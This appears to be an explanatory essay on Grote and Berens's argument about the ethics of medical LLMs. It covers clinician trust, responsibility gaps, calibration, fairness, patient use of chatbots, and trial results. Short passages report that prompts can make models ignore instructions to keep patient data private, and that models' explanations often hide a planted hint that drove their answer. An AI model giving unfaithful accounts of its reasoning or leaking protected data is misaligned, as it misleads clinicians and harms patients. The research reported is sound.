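# Thomas Grote and Philipp Berens on the ethics of medical large language models

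## What did Grote and Berens ask, and what did they answer?

Machine learning (ML) means building a computer system by fitting it to examples instead of writing its rules by hand. In medicine it has mostly produced models for a single defined task, such as grading eye disease from a photograph of the retina. Large language models (LLMs), by contrast, are fitted to very large amounts of text and answer open-ended requests in ordinary language, including medical ones. In *A paradigm shift?*, Grote and Berens (2024) ask whether and how the arrival of LLMs changes the ethics of medical AI. They answer that the main ethical problems continue those already debated about earlier medical ML, though all of them become more complex. They also see serious difficulties in testing LLMs clinically and in doing research on them that others can repeat.

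Grote and Berens published the article online on 25 March 2024. It appears in *Bioethics*, volume 38, issue 5, pages 383 to 390. This account is based on the article's abstract and on other papers by Grote and Berens.

Thomas Grote is a philosopher of machine learning with an emphasis on medicine, according to his University of Tübingen staff profile, *Thomas Grote*. He has since moved to the Technical University of Nuremberg. Philipp Berens is a data scientist who trained in bioinformatics and philosophy and works on making ML useful for understanding the retina, according to his ERM 2019 conference biography, *Philipp Berens*. He also directs the Hertie Institute for AI in Brain Health in Tübingen. Grote's website lists joint papers with Berens from 2020 on, the first about how algorithms affect clinicians' authority and accountability. In *How competitors become collaborators*, Grote and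 Berens (2022) partly attributed clinicians' overreliance on algorithms to false expectations and poorly calibrated confidence (calibration is how closely a system's stated confidence matches how often it is right). *Uncertainty, Evidence, and the Integration of Machine Learning into Medical Practice* (2023) examined clinicians' reasons for doubting an algorithm's output. Grote and Berens therefore helped to shape the "current debate" with which they find LLMs continuous, so they know it well and may also be quicker than most to recognise its problems in something new.

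### Normal science and paradigm shifts

The title borrows from Thomas Kuhn, the historian and philosopher of science who published *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* in 1962. Kuhn thought that a mature science alternates between normal and revolutionary periods. In a normal period, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* explains, researchers share basic theories, instruments and values, and work on solving puzzles. These puzzles are like crosswords in that the solver has good reason to expect a solution and knows roughly what sort of work will find it. In Kuhn's narrower sense of the word, a paradigm is an admired piece of past research that others use as a model for their own. It suggests new puzzles and ways to approach them, and provides a standard for judging solutions.

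Some results don't fit the framework that scientists share. Scientists ignore these anomalies or explain them away for as long as they can, but when enough troublesome ones pile up, they lose confidence in the framework. Kuhn called this a crisis. If the community then replaces the framework, the change is a revolution, or a paradigm shift, a phrase now in general use. The new framework may fail to explain a phenomenon that the old one could, which philosophers call Kuhn-loss.

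Grote and Berens write that medical ML, after a wave of breakthroughs in reading images and predicting risks, "has turned into a normal science". An earlier essay by Grote makes it fairly clear what that looks like in practice. *Where Algorithms and People Are Allies* (2021) describes a few high-profile studies, from 2016 on, in which an algorithm identified an illness from clinical images at least as accurately as specialists did. By 2021, Grote thought there might be an algorithm for nearly every illness with externally visible symptoms. This matches Kuhn's account of normal science rather well, because the early studies served as exemplars that researchers could follow for another disease by gathering images, training a network and comparing it with doctors.

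Calling this a normal science is at most partly praise, because a field can have a settled way of solving puzzles and still work on the wrong ones. In the 2021 essay, Grote complains that the standard comparison was unfair to the specialists, who had to judge from the image alone, without seeing the patient or the patient's records. The studies also could not show whether a doctor working with the algorithm would do better than either alone.

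### A retinal photograph and a question about failing sight

The easiest way to see what changes with LLMs is to compare two systems used for the same patient. Suppose the patient has diabetes, which can damage the blood vessels of the retina.

To build a single-purpose model for this damage, researchers collect many retinal photographs and ask specialists to grade each one, say from 0 (no disease) to 4 (the most advanced stage). The model is a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic operations with many adjustable numbers called parameters. It takes a photograph's pixel values as input and outputs a probability for each of the five grades. The training software compares this output with the specialist's grade. A common measure of error is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the network assigned to the correct grade. With the natural logarithm, the error is about 0.2 when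 *p* is 0.8 and about 2.3 when *p* is 0.1. The software adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over the collection many times. Finally, the researchers test the network on photographs that they did not use in training.

The finished model only grades a patient's photograph, for example as "grade 2", and gives a confidence score. It would probably grade a photograph of a teacup too, since it can't give any other kind of answer. For the model to detect a different disease, its developers would need new labels and another round of training.

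Now suppose the same patient types a question instead: "The sight in my left eye has been getting worse for two weeks, and I have diabetes. What could it be?" An LLM can respond even though no specialist ever graded the question. Its developers train it on text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words). *Foundation models for generalist medical artificial intelligence* (Moor, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) reports that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, was trained on hundreds of billions of them. The network takes in a stretch of text and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. The error is again −log *p*, where *p* is now the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Nobody has to label the text, because the correct next token is already in it. Researchers call this self-supervision.

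A model that only continues text is not much use as an adviser, since it may follow a question with another question. So developers usually have people rate the model's answers, then train it further to give answers like those rated highly. To answer the patient's question, the software runs the network, picks one of the likely next tokens, adds it to the text and repeats until the reply is complete. The reply might list a few possible causes, ask about pain or flashes of light, and advise seeing an eye doctor that day. If the patient asks again in slightly different words, the model may give a different reply.

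The two systems have more in common than their outputs suggest. Both are large networks trained to reduce a prediction error, and both end up with millions or billions of parameters that no one can read as reasons. This makes it hard to know why a model gave a particular output, a problem that philosophers of ML call opacity and that was a central topic of the earlier debate. This similarity is probably the best technical argument for expecting continuity.

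But the classifier was trained to agree with an eye specialist, while the LLM was trained first to match what people had written and then to produce what raters liked. Neither of the LLM's goals is the same as being right about this patient's eye, which is one reason LLMs sometimes hallucinate, that is, present a false statement as fact. The classifier's grade is either correct or not, and a second specialist can check it against the photograph. The LLM's written reply mixes a guess at the cause with a judgement about urgency and perhaps some reassurance, and it can be right on one of these and badly wrong on another.

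### The generalist proposal

In their abstract, Grote and Berens attribute the prediction of a paradigm shift to "prominent researchers", who expected medicine to move from single-purpose applications to generalist models driven by natural language. The April 2023 *Nature* paper by Moor and colleagues makes this kind of prediction. Jure Leskovec, a computer scientist and one of its authors, used the same term in *The promise* (2023), a Stanford University news article: "We see a paradigm shift coming in the field of medical AI."

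Most of the more than 500 AI models that the US Food and Drug Administration had approved for clinical medicine did only one or two tasks. In response, Moor and colleagues proposed a class of models called generalist medical AI, with three abilities that conventional systems lack. A user could give the model a new task by describing it in plain language, without retraining it. The model could accept and produce any mixture of text, images, laboratory results and other data. It would also represent medical knowledge, so that it could reason about unfamiliar cases and explain its conclusions in proper medical language. In one of their examples, a radiologist asks whether a mass on a brain scan is more likely a tumour or an abscess. In another, a surgical team that cannot find a rupture in the intestine asks the model to check the last fifteen minutes of video for a section they missed.

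Moor and colleagues acknowledged that no existing model had all three abilities in 2023. *Towards Generalist Biomedical AI*, an early attempt published in 2024, covered 14 tasks, from answering medical questions to interpreting mammograms. The shift has since gone ahead, though not quite as proposed. Much of what doctors and patients now use began as a general product for everybody. *The ethics of ChatGPT in medicine and healthcare*, a systematic review, treats LLMs as a possible case of a general-purpose technology moving quickly into a particular field. By March 2026, the review *Large language models in healthcare* was describing LLMs as increasingly common in clinical practice and on their way to becoming agents that support complex decisions.

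The shift from single-purpose to generalist medical models is only loosely a paradigm shift in Kuhn's sense. In his scheme a crisis comes first, but medical ML had no such crisis, because image classifiers were still improving when LLMs arrived. Moor and colleagues took their inspiration directly from models outside medicine. Kuhn-loss is the part of the scheme that fits best, because the shift partly gives up a reasonably good answer to the question of how well a system does its job. Developers of a single-purpose model had to validate it only for the use they had defined in advance. A generalist model can be given a task that nobody has tried before, so no one can list all the ways it might fail. Moor and colleagues count this among the main challenges. In the news article, Leskovec went further and called verification, knowing that the model is correct and not making things up, the biggest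 problem of all.

### The answer in its parts

Grote and Berens name six areas in which they expect the main problems to continue: trust, transparency, threats to patient autonomy, responsibility when clinicians and models work together, fairness, and privacy. The retinal classifier already raises problems in all six. An eye doctor has to decide how far to trust its grade and cannot see why it assigned grade 2. The patient may have to consent to treatment based on a result that no one can fully explain. If the grade is wrong and the patient loses sight, the doctor, the hospital and the manufacturer may each have contributed without any seeming fully to blame, which ethicists call a responsibility gap. The model may perform worse for groups that appear in few of the training photographs, and those photographs are sensitive health data.

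All of these problems also arise with the typed question about failing sight. Grote and Berens add that the way LLMs function makes each problem more complex. The challenges that Moor and colleagues had listed a year earlier show some of the ways this happens. Larger models threaten privacy because they are more prone to memorising pieces of their training data and repeating them to users, and someone with bad intentions can word a request so that a model ignores its instructions to keep patient information secret. Bias is harder to remove from a training set too large for anyone to inspect, and Moor and colleagues cite an evaluation in which social bias increased with the size of the model. Outputs are also harder to check. One radiologist can confirm a classification of one scan, but an answer that combines a diagnosis, a treatment recommendation and references to the literature might need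 a panel of specialists. These worries are not new, but each takes more people or more work to deal with than it did for a classifier.

The abstract treats clinical evaluation and the reliability of research separately from the six. Grote and Berens see "profound challenges" in evaluating LLMs clinically, and they think corporate interests threaten the reproducibility and replicability of medical studies of LLMs. Reproducibility is getting the same result again from the same data, model and method, while replicability is getting a consistent result from a new study of the same question. If a company owns the model and keeps its workings private, or withdraws it, researchers elsewhere cannot simply run the study again. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (2026) is about such withdrawals.

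### Two ways to read the continuity claim

The continuity claim is that the main ethical problems of medical LLMs continue those of earlier medical ML. In the abstract, Grote and Berens assert only that the kinds of problem are the same, not that existing remedies, such as a hospital committee's approval checklist, are enough.

Fairness belongs on the checklist for both the retinal classifier and the LLM, since either may give some patients worse answers than others, but the LLM needs a new procedure for testing it. The standard method for the classifier is to divide the test photographs by patient group, compute the accuracy for each, and look for gaps. The LLM has no single accuracy figure to split by group. People from different groups may describe the same failing sight in different words, and the replies may differ in urgency or tone without any of them containing a plain error.

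Grote and Berens themselves do not seem to hold the stronger view about remedies. Later the same year, Grote, Freiesleben and Berens (2024) published *Foundation models in healthcare require rethinking reliability*. (Foundation models are general, reusable models, including LLMs.) They would be unlikely to choose that title if they thought the existing tools were sufficient.

The claim that medical large language models raise familiar kinds of ethical problems has some outside support. *A systematic review of ethical considerations of large language models in healthcare* covers 27 papers, and bias and fairness is the most frequent main issue, with seven. Safety and reliability, transparency, and accountability have four each, and privacy has three. Most of these issues could also appear in a review of image classifiers. This is not strong evidence, though, because ethicists who learned their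 categories from the older debate will tend to sort new cases into them, and "trust" is broad enough to cover almost anything that could go wrong between a patient and a machine. Two of the papers are mainly about misinformation, which could be classed as a matter of trust or as a new problem. Broader categories make the claim easier to defend but less useful to a hospital deciding what to do differently.

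## Can clinicians trust a language model's advice, and who answers for it?

Grote and Berens were thinking of image classifiers when they described, in their first joint paper, from 2020, a case that philosophers still discuss. A clinician examines a patient's skin and concludes, with a confidence of 0.8, that the patient has disease x. An algorithm given the same evidence outputs disease y, with about the same confidence and no explanation. Grote and Berens ask whether she should wake her superior for another opinion, or whether he would be right to be annoyed because the algorithm has already supplied a clear diagnosis.

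### Why the two confidences do not combine

If both numbers were well calibrated, she could combine them by multiplying the odds. Suppose that x and y are the only possibilities, that both were equally likely at the start, and that she and the algorithm make their mistakes independently. Her 0.8 for x gives odds of 4 to 1 for x, and the algorithm's 0.8 for y gives odds of 1 to 4 for x. The product is even odds, so she could then choose by asking which disease is worse to miss.

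But deep neural networks tend to be overconfident. If the algorithm is right only 60% of the time when it outputs 0.8, its output is worth odds of only 1.5 to 1 for y. The combined odds then favour x by 4 to 1.5, a probability of about 0.73. If the clinician is overconfident to the same degree instead, the probability of y is 0.73. She can't know which of them is overconfident, and her feeling of being 80% sure may not correspond to any frequency.

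It is also doubtful that doctors and models make their errors independently. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, had 13 family doctors in Spain question simulated patients while an AI assistant ran either in view or hidden. When the hidden assistant's suggestion was wrong, the doctors still reached a matching diagnosis in 38.8% of cases, after statistical adjustment. Doctors and models evidently get some of the same misleading cases wrong, so their agreement is weaker evidence of a correct diagnosis than it seems.

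Grote and Berens find little help in the philosophy of disagreement. On the "equal weight" view, learning that an equally competent peer disagrees should make you less confident in your own judgement. They take this to favour deferring to the algorithm, but that doesn't really follow, because giving both judgements equal weight leads to even odds between them, not to the algorithm's conclusion. On the "steadfast" view, your own beliefs have a privileged status for you, so you may keep your conclusion. They call the result a stalemate.

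Grote and Berens don't think a doctor should rely only on her own judgement. Following the philosopher Fricker, they hold that it is reasonable to take someone's word if you recognise that the person is well placed to know, and better placed than you, and you have no evidence to the contrary. A junior doctor can often recognise this about an acclaimed specialist, but not about an algorithm, because algorithms are opaque.

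Grote and Berens follow Burrell in distinguishing three sources of opacity. A company may keep its model secret, which regulators could forbid. Doctors may lack the technical training to understand it, which better teaching could change. Or the mathematics may be too complex for any human to follow, which Grote and Berens regard as intrinsic to deep networks. The best remedy in 2020 was a picture showing which parts of an input image had influenced the model's output.

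Grote and Berens's 2020 paper reads better as an explanation of why doctors will defer to an AI system than as advice to do so. Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, cite it for the view that clinicians should defer, though they call this a milder version of deference. They quote its remark that deferring "would seem like a reasonable choice". In the original, that sentence opens with "It might be argued" and ends with "especially for a novice", and Grote and Berens warn in the next sentence that no algorithm is foolproof. A little later they write that deferring lacks proper epistemic support, although it remains compelling.

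Pozzi and colleagues' other objection is stronger. Grote and Berens say that the clinician basically has two options, to stick with her own judgment or defer to the system. Pozzi and colleagues imagine a stable 75-year-old with a small clot in the lung and a history of bleeding. An AI system recommends a full dose of blood thinners, while the doctor prefers to watch and wait, partly because the patient is afraid of the drugs. After seeing the recommendation, she might settle on a short course. There is sometimes a sensible compromise between two treatment plans, even if there may be none between two diagnoses. The doctor also knows what the patient has told her, which is information the system probably lacks.

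Better algorithms alone won't solve the problem. Marwaha, Choi and colleagues point out in *The Paradox of Dissonant Predictions* (2026) that an algorithm can outperform physicians only if it sometimes contradicts them, and that physicians don't know how to use its advice when it does.

### Blame, and the Watson example

The stalemate has ethical consequences because clinicians must justify what they do. Suppose the skin doctor knows the algorithm is usually accurate. If she defers to it and the diagnosis is wrong, she can point to its record, but if she trusts herself and is wrong, she has ignored evidence and may look irresponsible. Fear of blame therefore pushes her towards the algorithm even when her own judgement is better. This is a form of defensive medicine, in which doctors choose what protects them over what is best for the patient. Time pressure makes this worse, and once she leans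 towards y, she may read the evidence as confirming it.

Grote and Berens illustrate the problem of responsibility in institutions with IBM Watson Health's cancer system, which turned out to have made many wrong treatment recommendations. Citing the cardiologist Eric Topol's account, they report that IBM had trained it mostly on a small number of invented cases, with little real patient data. A clinician makes the final decision, but IBM built the system and a hospital may have pressed its doctors to use it, which leaves a responsibility gap. Grote and Berens suggest that closing the gap may require notions of shared or collective responsibility, but admit that it is unclear how those would work in law.

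Oddly, the same paper says that Watson could be classed as an advanced rule-based expert system. If so, the responsibility gap doesn't depend on neural networks, and any complicated product that several organisations build, buy and use could create one. This fits the continuity claim and extends it to older technology. Machine learning adds the problem that nobody may be able to find the mistake. A model can also cause harm without making an outright error, because hospitals that defer to it adopt whatever definition of the disease its training labels contain, perhaps from a country where doctors diagnose it differently.

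### Overreliance and the limits of explanation

In their 2022 paper, Grote and Berens attributed overreliance not only to false expectations and miscalibrated confidence but also to the lack of explanations and the social and technical setting in which people use the algorithm. They argued that successful collaboration would also require clinicians to adjust. *Uncertainty, Evidence, and the Integration of Machine Learning into Medical Practice* adds reasons for doubt that training clinicians cannot remove, including poor medical data and the lack of a good theory of why deep learning works.

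The remark about novices now looks risky. Grote's 2021 essay cites studies in which novices in particular dropped their own diagnosis for an algorithm's, including when the algorithm was wrong. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Because novices know least, they have the best reason to defer and are the least likely to notice when they shouldn't.

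In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote (2023) considers whether explanations would help. He argues that opacity matters only where it interferes with some purpose, and he identifies two such purposes in medicine: ensuring that a model works outside its training conditions, and helping doctors and models decide well together. He mentions models that detected Covid-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. Many relied on text markers, image edges or the position of the patient's shoulders, and a doctor who knew this would trust them less.

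The usual remedy is to explain outputs afterwards, for example with a saliency map, which colours the parts of an image that influenced the result. Grote objects that such a map shows doctors which parts mattered but not what about them mattered. The map may not even reflect how the model reached its output. When researchers replaced a trained network's parameters with random ones, the maps often hardly changed.

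Some philosophers would give up on explanation and test models in randomised trials, as we test drugs. Grote replies that a drug's effects usually carry over to a new hospital better than a model's do. One model for diabetic eye disease outperformed specialists during development, but many of the photographs taken in a poorly lit Thai clinic were ungradable. Grote prefers models designed to be understandable. Very simple models may not be feasible for the hardest medical tasks, so he favours deep networks with interpretable components, such as a network that examines mammograms by comparing cases, as a radiologist does. This approach is hard to apply to LLMs because a hospital normally buys access to a finished general model. The hospital can't rebuild that model to work as a radiologist does and can only prompt it to explain its answers.

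### When the algorithm can argue back

Grote and Berens foresaw one solution in 2020. People are bad at judging their own arguments but good at finding faults in other people's, so a doctor who argues a case through with a colleague will probably reach a better diagnosis. They wrote that this was not yet feasible with algorithms but might become so. The skin doctor can now ask an LLM why it favours y, object that the rash is in the wrong place, and get a relevant reply within seconds.

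However, the reply is also generated text, and nothing in the way an LLM works guarantees that the reasons it gives are what produced its answer. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) calls this the clearest gap in the testing of clinical reasoning and identifies one study as the closest to a direct clinical test.

That study, *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026), put 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam to ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini Pro 2.5. Each model had to give up to five reasoning steps and tie each one to a quotation from the question. The researchers then blanked out the quoted text for one step at a time and asked the question again. Only about 10% of the removals changed the answer.

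This evidence is less damning than it sounds, because if four findings all point to the same disease, removing any one of them may change nothing even though all four counted. Afolabi and colleagues accept that removing single steps gives only a lower bound on how much the steps matter. They also report that removing steps corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than it made right answers wrong. But the models got only 8 to 14 of the 100 questions wrong originally, so the correction rates are based on very few questions, and overall accuracy fell slightly.

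Their experiment with hints is more convincing. The researchers added a line to the question stating that a wrong option was correct. ChatGPT's answers matched the false hint 74% of the time, Claude's 80% and Gemini's 85%. Accuracy dropped by 65 to 74 percentage points. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations, while Claude did in about half the cases. The explanations therefore often left out what had largely determined the answer. Not every irrelevant cue had this effect. The models' choices barely changed when the examples in the prompt always had the correct answer in position B.

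A doctor who types "I think this is x, do you agree?" gives the model a hint of roughly this kind. She may get x back with a plausible-sounding argument and count it as a second opinion. It would be safer to ask for the model's answer before stating her own view.

If a model's argument is good, its faithfulness arguably doesn't matter for the case in front of the doctor, because she can check each step against the patient and the textbook. But she also uses explanations to judge whether to trust the model next time, and for that she needs the real cause of its answer. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) tested several models on 150 exam questions and found that correct answers often came with less faithful explanations than incorrect ones. This may be because models rely less on the details when a question is easy.

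### Hallucination as miscalibration

The classifier at least gave clinicians a number for its confidence, even if they may have had reason to distrust it. An LLM's reply to an ordinary question usually contains no such number, so clinicians have only its tone to go by. The network does compute probabilities, but they are for the next token, and a fluent false sentence can consist entirely of likely tokens. Clinicians can ask the model how sure it is, but its answer is also generated text, and someone would have to check it against results.

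Hallucination is easier to understand as a failure of calibration than as a new kind of defect. Any adviser sometimes lacks the answer, and a well-calibrated one indicates when that happens. Suppose two models can each reliably answer 80 of 100 questions. One guesses at the remaining 20 and gets two right, while the other responds "I don't know" to all 20. The guesser has higher accuracy, 82% against 80%, but it also gives 18 false answers that look just like its true ones. The second model is clearly better for a doctor, because she can tell when to look elsewhere.

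The hallucination rate can be fairly low in practice. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* describes a review of 1,469 patient records from 16 Kenyan clinics where an LLM commented on clinicians' notes in 2024. Physicians found hallucinations in 3.4% of encounters, mostly acronyms or drug names that the model had expanded wrongly. They found actively harmful recommendations in 7.8%, so removing every hallucination would probably still leave much of the danger. A low rate can also lead clinicians to trust the model too much. At 3.4%, a clinician sees on average about 28 encounters without a hallucination for each one that has one, which is rather like the run of correct suggestions that Dratsch and colleagues used to build up trust.

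### What happens when clinicians use LLMs

Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, ran an early randomised trial of physicians using a language model. Fifty physicians worked through written cases, and half of the physicians had GPT-4 as well as their usual resources. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points above the physicians without it. So the physicians who had the model mostly failed to benefit from its good advice, which is the opposite of overreliance.

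*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial of how flawed AI advice affects physicians' diagnoses. Forty-four physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course on using AI critically, diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. About 70% of participants consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Physicians offered sound advice scored 84.9% on average and those offered the flawed set scored 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14 points. Since half of the flawed set was sound, the drop in scores was probably larger in the cases with planted errors. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether flawed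 advice is worse than none.

Clinicians can benefit more from a language model's advice when it explains its reasoning. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to four groups and gave each radiologist 20 cases with scans. One group worked alone. The others saw GPT-4's output as a diagnosis with little or no explanation, as a ranked list of five diagnoses, or as step-by-step reasoning. The step-by-step group was 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the group working alone. The other two formats gave gains of 5.0 and 2.5 points, neither clearly different from zero.

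Spitzer and colleagues conclude that explanations help physicians catch the model's errors, but their figures on wrong advice don't obviously support that. When the diagnosis and explanation were both wrong, radiologists gave the model's diagnosis in 30.4% of cases if they saw the reasoning, 30.6% if they saw only the diagnosis, and 80.0% if they saw the ranked list. More likely, the reasoning made radiologists more willing to accept correct advice. The step-by-step outputs were also right slightly more often, though their advantage remained when the researchers controlled for that.

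Some of those shared errors aren't overreliance, because doctors can make the same mistake without seeing the assistant's suggestion. In the Spanish simulation, doctors who could see a wrong suggestion gave a matching diagnosis in 55.8% of cases, compared with 38.8% among doctors who couldn't see it. With only 13 doctors, the difference was not statistically significant. Overall, the assistant helped doctors include the correct diagnosis in their top three, which they did in 74.6% of consultations with it and 62.3% without. The simulation used GPT-4o, and much stronger models have appeared since. If these models make fewer errors, deferring to them should do less harm, but doctors should also get less practice in noticing errors.

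*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test, which involved real patients. The trial randomised 103 clinical officers in Kenya, practitioners with a three-year diploma, to work with or without an LLM that checked their notes. Among 9,691 patients, treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% with the LLM and 2.0% without. With adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds ratio was 0.77 in the LLM's favour, but the 95% interval, from 0.55 to 1.08, includes 1, which would mean no effect. Expert reviewers did rate the officers' written diagnoses and treatment plans higher when the officers had the LLM.

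The reviewers also examined 1,000 of the most urgent alerts and rated 918 as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Of the 1,000, the officers fully followed 195, partly followed 573 and ignored 232. Fear of blame didn't make them defer much to the system, perhaps because nobody rewarded or enforced its use. But in the earlier Kenyan review, 67 of the 115 harmful recommendations ended up in the final notes. So clinicians can rely too much or too little on the same kind of tool, and telling them to trust it less would address only the over-reliance.

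### Who answers for the LLM's mistake?

More parties contribute to the advice than in the Watson case. The assistant in the Spanish simulation comes from the company Medsys AI but runs on OpenAI's general models, which Medsys did not retrain. Its software transcribes the consultation, retrieves passages from more than 1,000 clinical guidelines and transfers material between several components. A wrong suggestion might come from OpenAI's model, the transcription, an outdated guideline or the way Medsys connected the parts. It might also come from the doctor, whose choice of questions for the patient determined what information the assistant had. With a classifier, she supplied a photograph, and its quality was usually easy to judge.

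A rule that a human must make the final decision roughly amounts to making the clinician answer for everything. This would be simple, but it assumes that she can tell good advice from bad. Experts who reviewed the officers' responses to the 1,000 urgent alerts judged that 71.6% of the decisions to follow or not follow the advice were unjustified. The experts had time and could discuss a case, while the median consultation in the trial lasted 11 minutes. A system like this also records every warning a clinician dismissed. If courts or employers start using these records, the defensive deference that Grote and Berens worried about in 2020 could become much more common.

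## What changes when patients consult the model themselves?

In their 2020 paper, Grote and Berens also worried about how algorithms affect patients' choices. They took up the ethicist Rosalind McDougall's argument that software for recommending treatments could bring back medical paternalism, with "computer knows best" replacing "doctor knows best". Such software has to rank treatments by some criterion, and ranking them by life expectancy will badly serve a patient who cares more about avoiding pain. If the doctor simply reads out the top option, the patient doesn't get to decide which matters more.

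Grote and Berens called this analysis basically correct and thought that opacity made the problem worse. A patient who doesn't know how confident the algorithm is, or why it recommends a treatment, may not be well equipped to consent to it, and consent could then become a legal formality. They admitted that nobody had settled which facts about a statistical model a patient needs to know. Values can also enter earlier, through the definitions of disease in the model's training labels.

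A good doctor could fix much of this by asking what the patient wants and then recommending the second option on the list. The argument is therefore about a doctor who could mediate between the software and the patient but doesn't.

### Fairness and the final decision

Grote and Berens also expected errors to affect some groups of patients more than others. A model trained mostly on data from middle-aged Westerners may do worse for patients of East Asian ancestry. They suggested using more varied data and requiring a second opinion from another clinician for patients in disadvantaged groups.

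In *On Algorithmic Fairness in Medical Practice*, Grote and the philosopher Geoff Keeling trace bias to gaps in the training data, doctors' past mistreatment of some groups, and badly chosen targets. Their example of a bad target is health costs, which an American algorithm used to predict patients' need for care. Because Black patients had less access to care, less was spent on them, so they were considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score.

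Grote and Keeling argue that the final decision is what matters morally. If a clinician knows that an algorithm is less accurate for a minority and corrects for it, the bias is "morally uninteresting". If no human is involved, the algorithm's decision is final, so its unfairness matters in itself.

Grote and Keeling (2022), in *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning*, describe a case in which a biased algorithm can make care fairer, depending on how the clinician uses it. A clinician grading knee pain from X-rays has an accuracy of 0.7 for Black patients and 0.9 for white patients, and the algorithm's accuracies are the reverse. If she always defers to the algorithm, the final decisions are unfair to white patients. If she averages her pain scores with the algorithm's, Grote and Keeling put the accuracy at 0.8 for both groups. If she defers only when she is unsure and the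 algorithm is confident, they expect about 0.9 for both.

These figures are rougher than they look, because averaging two scores doesn't average their accuracies, and the 0.9 requires well-calibrated confidence, which neither doctors nor neural networks reliably have. But the main point, that you can't judge the fairness of care from the algorithm alone, still holds.

It is unclear which half of the argument applies when someone types symptoms into a chatbot at home. No clinician is there to correct the answer, but the patient still makes the final decision about whether to go to hospital. In effect, the patient has taken over the clinician's job of noticing when the advice is wrong, usually without knowing much medicine or the model's error rates.

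### Who asks, and what they use

Many people now consult chatbots about their health. Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* reports a June 2026 survey of 3,488 US adults, in which 34% used chatbots for at least one of eight health purposes, 25% to work out what was causing symptoms and 15% to help decide whether to see a doctor. KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, found that 29% of US adults used AI for health information at least monthly, up from 17% two years earlier. About one user in five gave the cost of seeing a provider as a major reason, so some of them may get no advice without a chatbot.

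In 2026 AI companies began to aim health products directly at patients. On 7 January OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a free service that gives health guidance and advises users how urgently to see a clinician. In *My Doctor, the Chatbot?*, a University of Potsdam interview, the medical ethicist Robert Ranisch mentions Claude for Healthcare as another example and compares the large-scale use of such products to a huge real-world experiment. OpenAI also changed its general product. According to *Comparative evaluation of large language models for esophageal cancer patient education*, the version that became ChatGPT's default in May 2026 was better at recognising urgent cases, asking about context and expressing uncertainty.

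### The Oxford study

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested whether LLMs help people decide what to do about symptoms. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and revised them until they agreed on the best course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who had not seen those answers, listed the conditions worth considering.

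The Oxford-led team then recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups each used a different LLM (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The control group could use whatever they normally would at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Participants worked through up to two scenarios as though the symptoms were their own, and each group supplied 600 responses.

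The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models, and checked what the models had told the participants:

| Model | Relevant condition named, model alone | Right course of action, model alone | Relevant condition mentioned in conversation with a participant |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 64.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 48.8% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 55.5% | 73.2% |

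Participants using an LLM did much worse than the models alone, naming a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and choosing the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right course of action about as often but was clearly better at naming relevant conditions, with odds of success 1.76 times those of the LLM users. If the LLM users named a relevant condition in a third of cases, that ratio implies that the control group did so in about 47%.

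The models identified a relevant condition about 95% of the time on their own, but mentioned one only about 69% of the time with participants. This was partly because participants left things out. In 16 of the 30 transcripts that the researchers read closely, the first message gave only partial information. The larger loss came afterwards, when participants failed to pick out the right suggestion. The models suggested 2.2 conditions per conversation on average, and 34% of these were correct. Participants' final answers were little better than a random choice from those suggestions, with 38.7% of the conditions they listed being correct.

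The models also gave inconsistent advice. Two people sent very similar descriptions of the symptoms of a bleed around the brain. One was told to lie down in a dark room, and the other was told to seek emergency care.

Users deserve less of the blame for errors about the course of action, which matter more for safety. The models alone were right only 56% of the time, so much of the failure came from them rather than from badly worded questions.

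Participants received £2.25 and their symptoms were invented, so they may have taken less care than a frightened patient would, though they were probably also calmer. The bigger limitation is that Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and much stronger models have appeared since. The researchers expected newer models to score higher on medical tests but were unsure whether users would benefit.

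### Tests of newer systems

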